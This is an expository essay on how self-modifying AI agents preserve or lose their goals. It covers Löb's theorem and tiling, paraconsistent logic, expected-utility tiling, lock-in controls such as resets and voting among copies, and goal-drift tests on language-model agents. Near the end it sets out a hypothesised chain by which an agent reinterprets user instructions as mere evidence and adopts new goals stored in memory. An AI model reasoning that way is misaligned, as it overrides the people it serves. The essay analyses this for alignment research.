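To keep a goal, an agent needs a reason to keep it and must be able to tell which of its possible future selves would share it. The agent can judge this only by its own beliefs about what the goal requires. If those beliefs contradict one another, it may change its goal while trying to preserve it.

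### A repair that changes the goal

Suppose a town asks an agent to protect its residents from floods. The agent believes that all residents are on the town's roll, that Ana is a resident, and that Ana is not on the roll. Any two of these beliefs are consistent, so the agent can repair the contradiction by giving up any one of the three. The agent also knows that Ben, who lives in a caravan by the river, is not on the roll, but it has no other evidence about whether he is a resident.

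| Belief the agent gives up | What it concludes | Does it protect Ana? | Does it protect Ben? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents are on the roll | The roll is incomplete | Yes | Perhaps, after checking |
| Ana is a resident | Ana is a visitor | No | No |
| Ana is not on the roll | The roll lists her, perhaps under another name | Yes | No |

In every case the agent still has the goal "protect the town's residents", word for word, but whom it protects depends on which beliefs are most entrenched. An agent that trusts official records most will conclude that Ana is a visitor. An agent that trusts its newest beliefs most will give up whichever of the three it acquired first. If it met Ana before it learned about the roll, it will leave her out. If it started with the rule about the roll, it will protect her and become unsure about Ben.

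Whether the agent's goal has changed, or only its belief about Ana, depends on what "resident" means. If it means anyone who in fact lives in the town, only the belief has changed, and the agent can discover its mistake, for instance by noticing that Ana's lights are on every night. But the agent may treat the rule about the roll as part of what "resident" means. Giving up the rule then changes what the agent is trying to do, and if it keeps the rule, Ana's lights are no evidence that she is a resident.

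Self-modification can turn a mistaken belief into a different goal. Suppose the agent, whose goal is to protect the town's residents, has wrongly concluded that Ana is a visitor. It then designs a faster successor with the simpler goal of protecting everyone on the roll. The agent believes the two goals cover the same people, so it has no objection to the change. But the successor would have no reason to protect Ana even if it learned that she had lived in the town for thirty years.

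An agent that has not noticed the contradiction can go wrong in more ways. It might approve both a successor that protects only people on the roll and one that also protects Ana, because each design fits some of its beliefs.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

A more careful agent might demand proof that a successor will serve its goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied such agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski explains that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them will preserve them when it modifies itself or builds a successor.

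Suppose agent A acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the act achieves its goal. It wants to build agent B, which will follow the same rule in the same system. A can't check each of B's acts in advance, because if it could, it would have little need for B. So A has to prove that whatever B proves is true. For example, if B proves that opening the floodgate protects the residents, then opening it does protect them. This requirement seems modest, since A already acts on its own proofs in T.

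Write □φ for "T proves φ". A needs to prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ that B might act on. But according to Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ itself. This holds for any system that can express enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs and for which three facts hold:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- T proves □φ → □□φ.

The proof also needs a self-referential sentence ψ, which amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then it also proves each of the following:

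1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), and (□ψ → φ) → ψ. (This is how we constructed ψ.)
2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). (From the first half of line 1, by the first two facts.)
3. □ψ → □φ. (From line 2, because □ψ implies □□ψ.)
4. □ψ → φ. (From line 3, because we supposed that □φ implies φ.)
5. ψ. (From line 4 and the second half of line 1.)
6. □ψ. (Because T has just proved ψ.)
7. φ. (From lines 4 and 6.)

So A can prove that B would be right about the floodgate only if A can already prove that opening it protects the residents, in which case A doesn't need B's proof. If T proved □φ → φ for every sentence φ, it would prove every sentence and so be inconsistent.

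An agent A can trust its successor B only if B reasons in a strictly weaker system, as *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains. If B reasons in a system T, for example, A could use T together with the axiom that everything T proves is true. This stronger system can prove that T is sound, but not that it is sound itself. An agent that starts five such steps above T can build a line of only five trusted successors, each reasoning in a weaker system than the last. An agent has the same problem trusting its own future self, which reasons in the same system it does.

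A classical agent with inconsistent axioms can prove that it can trust its successors, because it can prove anything. If T includes the three beliefs about Ana, it proves both that she is on the roll and that she isn't. By explosion, it also proves that opening the floodgate protects the residents, that keeping it shut protects them, and that a successor which only counts paperclips protects them. The agent's action then depends on which proof it finds first. The absurd proofs may well come first, because an agent that has derived a contradiction can reach any conclusion in two more lines, while a genuine proof that a flood plan works could be very long.

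### Paraconsistent tiling agents

In the draft *Tiling Agents*, an author posting as IAFF User 4 tries to solve both problems by basing arithmetic on LP, a logic in which a sentence can be both true and false. The resulting system, PA⋆, proves □φ → φ for every sentence φ without proving every sentence. In the discussion of the draft, IAFF User 4 says this lets a parent agent prove whatever its child can prove. The parent would not need a stronger system than the child, and a contradiction about Ana would not justify every plan.

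Some step in the proof of Löb's theorem must fail in PA⋆, and a commenter asked which one it was. IAFF User 4 had no definite answer, but suggested that a form of modus ponens (the inference from p and "if p then q" to q) might fail, or that the self-referential sentence used in the proof might not exist in the right form.

In LP itself, the problem is the conditional, "if … then". The proof of Löb's theorem only applies conditionals and chains them together, without using explosion or even negation. If "if p then q" just means "¬p or q", LP allows neither applying conditionals nor chaining them. For example, suppose p is true, q is both true and false, and r is false. Then "if p then q" and "if q then r" are at least true, but "if p then r" is false.

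A paraconsistent logic with a stronger conditional may not escape the problem. An essay in Inference compares Löb's theorem with Curry's paradox, which concerns the sentence "if this sentence is true, then φ". If we suppose the sentence is true, then what it asserts holds, so φ follows. This shows that if the sentence is true, then φ. That is what the sentence asserts, so it is true, and φ follows whatever φ is. This argument doesn't use explosion either. IAFF User 4 warns that the paradox makes a system trivial if the system lets an agent shorten "if p, then if p then q" to "if p then q".

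The conditional that Girard and Tanaka added to LP allows both that step and modus ponens, so it would also restore Löb's theorem for an agent whose reasoning about proofs obeyed the three facts above.

With LP's own conditional, A may be unable to use the trust it has proved. Suppose A proves □φ → φ and then learns that B has proved φ. A can't simply conclude φ, because modus ponens fails in LP if □φ is both true and false. IAFF User 4 says that almost everything of interest in PA⋆ is consistent, and modus ponens is safe wherever there is no conflict. To rely on this, A would have to assume that its beliefs about B's proofs are consistent.

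Another commenter asked when proving that an act achieves a goal guarantees that it does. The procrastination paradox shows that it doesn't always. Suppose an agent has to press a button but can do it on any day. It trusts that its future self won't wait unless that self has proved that somebody will press the button later. So it concludes that the button will get pressed even if it does nothing today. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button.

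The commenter asked whether there is a class of sentences that are true whenever PA⋆ proves them. If not, the commenter wanted to know whether there was any assurance that the agent would do better than one that used Peano arithmetic plus an axiom stating that the resulting system is consistent. That is a low standard, because such a system is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The discussion leaves both questions open.

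An agent using PA⋆ might even prove both that opening the floodgate protects the residents and that it does not. The draft suggested what an agent could do on realising this. But as a commenter pointed out, nothing in the design lets the agent realise it, because the agent acts as soon as it can prove that an act achieves the goal. The commenter considered a stricter rule, under which the agent performs an act a only if it can prove

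(a → G) ∧ ¬(a → ¬G),

where G states that the agent achieves its goal. The second half is meant to ensure that the act does not also defeat the goal, but the commenter doubted that a paraconsistent logic could easily express this. IAFF User 4 thought that the rule might work, and that paraconsistent agents should have to follow it. Otherwise they would do things that they can prove will fail.

The commenter's doubt is justified in LP. Suppose the agent performs a, and G is both true and false. Then a → G is also both true and false, as are a → ¬G and its negation. The whole condition is therefore at least true, even though the agent fails as well as succeeds.

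The agent could instead act only if it has *not* proved a → ¬G. It cannot in general be sure that no such proof exists, but a sensible precaution would be to search for an hour and refuse to act if it found one. However, A would then need to predict what B will fail to prove within an hour, which is harder than trusting what B does prove.

The agent could state the condition properly with a consistency operator, which marks the claims that behave classically. But the logics of formal inconsistency that provide this operator keep the classical rules for "if … then", so Löb's theorem also holds in them if provability obeys the three facts.

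### Believing in one's own consistency

Löb's theorem also applies to belief, if we read □ as "the agent believes". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, examines what this does to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, following the logician Raymond Smullyan. In the most common logic of belief, known as KD45, agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, know their own minds, and never believe a contradiction. If such an agent can also form beliefs about self-referential sentences, the assumption of consistency leads to disaster:

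1. The agent does not believe a contradiction. (This is an axiom.)
2. So if the agent believes a contradiction, then the contradiction is true. (This follows from line 1, because the "if" part is false.)
3. The agent believes line 2. (It believes everything that the logic proves.)
4. So the agent believes a contradiction. (By Löb's theorem.)

The usual logic of knowledge includes the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. The agent knows this axiom, so by Löb's theorem it knows every sentence, including the false ones.

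A designer could try to avoid these results by forbidding self-reference, but Ahrenbach argues that such a logic would not describe people or advanced AI systems. Theories of common knowledge, which economists use to study games, already include self-referential sentences. He proposes two logics that avoid the problem by relaxing axioms.

He also mentions the more radical option of keeping Löb's theorem and dropping the axiom that knowledge is true or that beliefs are consistent. He leaves this to future work, noting that people could then know falsehoods. Dropping the axiom that beliefs are consistent seems less drastic. Like the author in the preface paradox, an agent that admits its beliefs may be inconsistent never takes the first step towards the disaster.

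Such an agent would need a reason other than proof to trust its successors. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that the agent should hold this trust outside its formal system, as a belief about how its symbols correspond to the world. A chess program that doesn't know about castling can follow its rules of inference perfectly and still be wrong about a game, and nothing inside its system will reveal the mistake. Under this proposal, an agent starts out less than certain that its reasoning is reliable, tests it in practice, and adapts when it fails.

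A critic replied that this only moves the problem. An agent that believes everything a system L proves is true can trust agents that use L alone. But it reasons with L plus this extra belief, so it still can't trust agents like itself. The proposer answered that agent A needs to trust only the proofs agent B gives in L, whatever else B believes. The critic still couldn't see what the new agent would do differently.

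The proposal does help explain the flood agent's difficulty, though. Whether the agent serves its goal depends on which people the word "resident" refers to, and the agent can't settle that by examining proofs.

### Expected utility in place of proof

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility and follow versions of updateless decision theory. An updateless agent uses its initial probabilities to choose what it will do after each possible observation, and does not reconsider when its probabilities change.

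One of their theorems concerns an agent that makes an observation o and can then either modify itself or not. Let m be any act of self-modification, and let a range over the acts that leave the agent as it is. Then

E(u | the agent does m after o) ≤ the highest value of E(u | the agent does a after o),

where E(u | …) is the utility the agent expects under that condition. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, although it may be indifferent.

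The theorem depends on two assumptions. The first is fairness, which means that an agent that rewrites itself to behave in a certain way can expect the same utility as if it had behaved that way without the rewrite. The second is that the agent expects the choices its present decision rule will make in the future to be as good as any it could impose on itself now. If both hold, the agent has nothing to gain by modifying itself.

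But the theorem also assumes that the agent has coherent credences and is logically omniscient, meaning it knows everything that follows from what it knows. The flood agent meets neither condition. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to remove the assumption of omniscience by combining a logical inductor with the bounded agents of Oesterheld and colleagues. It finds that errors in the agent's trust in itself add up but do not multiply. If the errors at three steps of the argument are at most 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the agent will overvalue self-modification by at most 0.04. Under further assumptions, these errors shrink to zero on average as the agent learns. One version of this result assumes something about how the agent's choices in different situations are related, and another requires the agent to explore.

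A guarantee about the average is reassuring for an agent that makes many small bets, but less so for one that can rewrite itself. An agent that loses €1 in round 4 can do better in round 5, but one that replaces its goal in round 4 will use the new goal in round 5 and has no reason to count the change as a loss.

In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions seem less suspicious. He also describes a colleague's earlier result for agents based on logical induction as limited. He expects such work mainly to help AI systems trust other AI systems whose values are completely specified, and he thinks tiling theory is still far from giving useful advice about real AI systems. In *Coherent Care*, from February 2026, he was still trying to choose an achievable theorem to work on next.

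### Putting off the repair

An agent that tolerates its contradiction about Ana does not yet have to decide who is a resident. It could mark the three beliefs as doubtful, protect everyone who would count as a resident under any of the repairs, and ask the town clerk. If Ana turns out to be a visitor, the agent has used a few sandbags unnecessarily. An agent that restored consistency at once might have left her unprotected because of a spelling mistake in the roll.

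Sometimes the agent can't put off deciding how strong Ana's claim is. It has to decide if she and someone on the roll both need the last seat in the boat, or if it wants to give a successor a precise list of people to protect.

The longer the agent puts off resolving its conflicts, the harder it becomes to predict what it will eventually do. Ten separate conflicts, each with three possible resolutions, could end in 59,049 different ways. Testing the agent before it resolves them would reveal little about which goals it will have afterwards.

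An agent that has not noticed the conflict can't ask for help, and it may settle the question itself during the first task that brings the three beliefs together. An agent that has noticed and contained the conflict has a record of it, so the town can decide what it meant by "resident" before the agent does. If the agent instead accepts as true that Ana both is and is not a resident, it has no reason to revise these beliefs. Its goal may then be very stable, but the agent can't use that goal to decide whether to protect her.

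*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI could make it feasible to preserve goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Error-correcting codes and copies in many places could protect a detailed description of the goals. Keeping AI systems motivated by that description while they learn is harder. Learning need not affect values that a system stores separately from its knowledge, but people seem to store theirs as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AI systems do the same, new experiences might shift their values.

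To limit such drift, an institution could start a fresh copy of a system with the original values for each important or unfamiliar decision, and tell it only what it needs to know. It could frequently reset systems that do routine work. It could also put decisions to a vote among many systems with different backgrounds. If each of 11 systems had an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that most had drifted would be about 0.03%.

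These methods would preserve a contradiction as reliably as everything else. Every fresh copy of the flood agent would have the same three beliefs about Ana. If all the copies learned later facts in the same order, they might all make the same wrong repair and vote for it unanimously. Finnveden and colleagues suggest informing copies in different ways. This would help here because some copies would then protect Ana and others would not. Finnveden and colleagues treat irresolvable disagreement between systems with different experiences as a sign that something may be wrong, and they expect that in most cases designers could find the reason and change the system.

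If designers could not prevent drift in their systems' values, a cautious institution could keep the systems away from whatever causes it. In the extreme, it could stop all reasoning that might change their values, including progress in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. This is mainly a claim about feasibility, and they hope that few institutions would refuse to do philosophy.

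### Goal drift in language-model agents

Error-correcting codes can protect a language model's weights, but the weights contain no plain statement of its goals. An agent built on such a model may have to work out what its goals are, much as the flood agent had to work out who is a resident. In doing so, it could reason its way to new ones:

1. An agent that works on long tasks has to check whether each subgoal still serves the larger goal behind it.
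2. A user's request looks much like another subgoal, so the agent may ask what larger goal it serves.
3. Training shaped the agent's highest goals without stating them clearly, so the agent is unsure of the answer.
4. To find one, it considers hypothetical situations unlike any in its training, and there it may interpret its goals in ways its designers did not expect.
5. If it has a long-term memory, it can store its conclusion and act on it in later tasks.

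The fourth step is the most doubtful. People can think about why they get thirsty, and even wish they didn't, without becoming any less thirsty. Training may give a model a tendency to follow instructions that is just as hard to reason away. But hunger strikers feel hungry and still refuse to eat, sometimes until they die, for goals they adopted by reasoning.

The agent also does not have to reject its old goal. It might conclude that its purpose was always to give users what they really need, and that their instructions were only evidence of those needs. The flood agent could similarly conclude that its purpose was always to protect the people on the roll.

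In 2024, Lucassen and colleagues tested models for two tendencies that could make such changes more likely: stepping back from a subgoal after learning something that would have changed the model's priorities, and having preferences that are unstable when the model reconsiders them. Among the models tested, larger and more capable ones showed more of both. Designers can't simply train models never to step back, because an agent that never reconsidered its subgoals would waste a lot of effort on pointless ones. These preliminary tests examined conditions for goal change and did not show a model adopting a new highest goal.

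Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured changes in behaviour more directly in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They gave each agent a goal in its instructions, then exposed it to competing objectives during a long task. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the hardest setting, but all the agents drifted to some extent. Drift was associated with the agents' growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as the text got longer.

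That association suggests that the agents drifted more from habit than from reflection, so the experiment is weak evidence for the argument that agents will reason their way to new goals. The experiment also tested goals written in the instructions, which a designer can repeat at every step, and used models well behind today's best.

A closer test would give an agent the three beliefs about Ana among the many other facts of a long task, then have it write instructions for a successor. Researchers would repeat the test for all six orderings of the beliefs. If the successor protected Ana under some orderings but not others, the agent would have failed to preserve its goal, even if every copy reported that it had.
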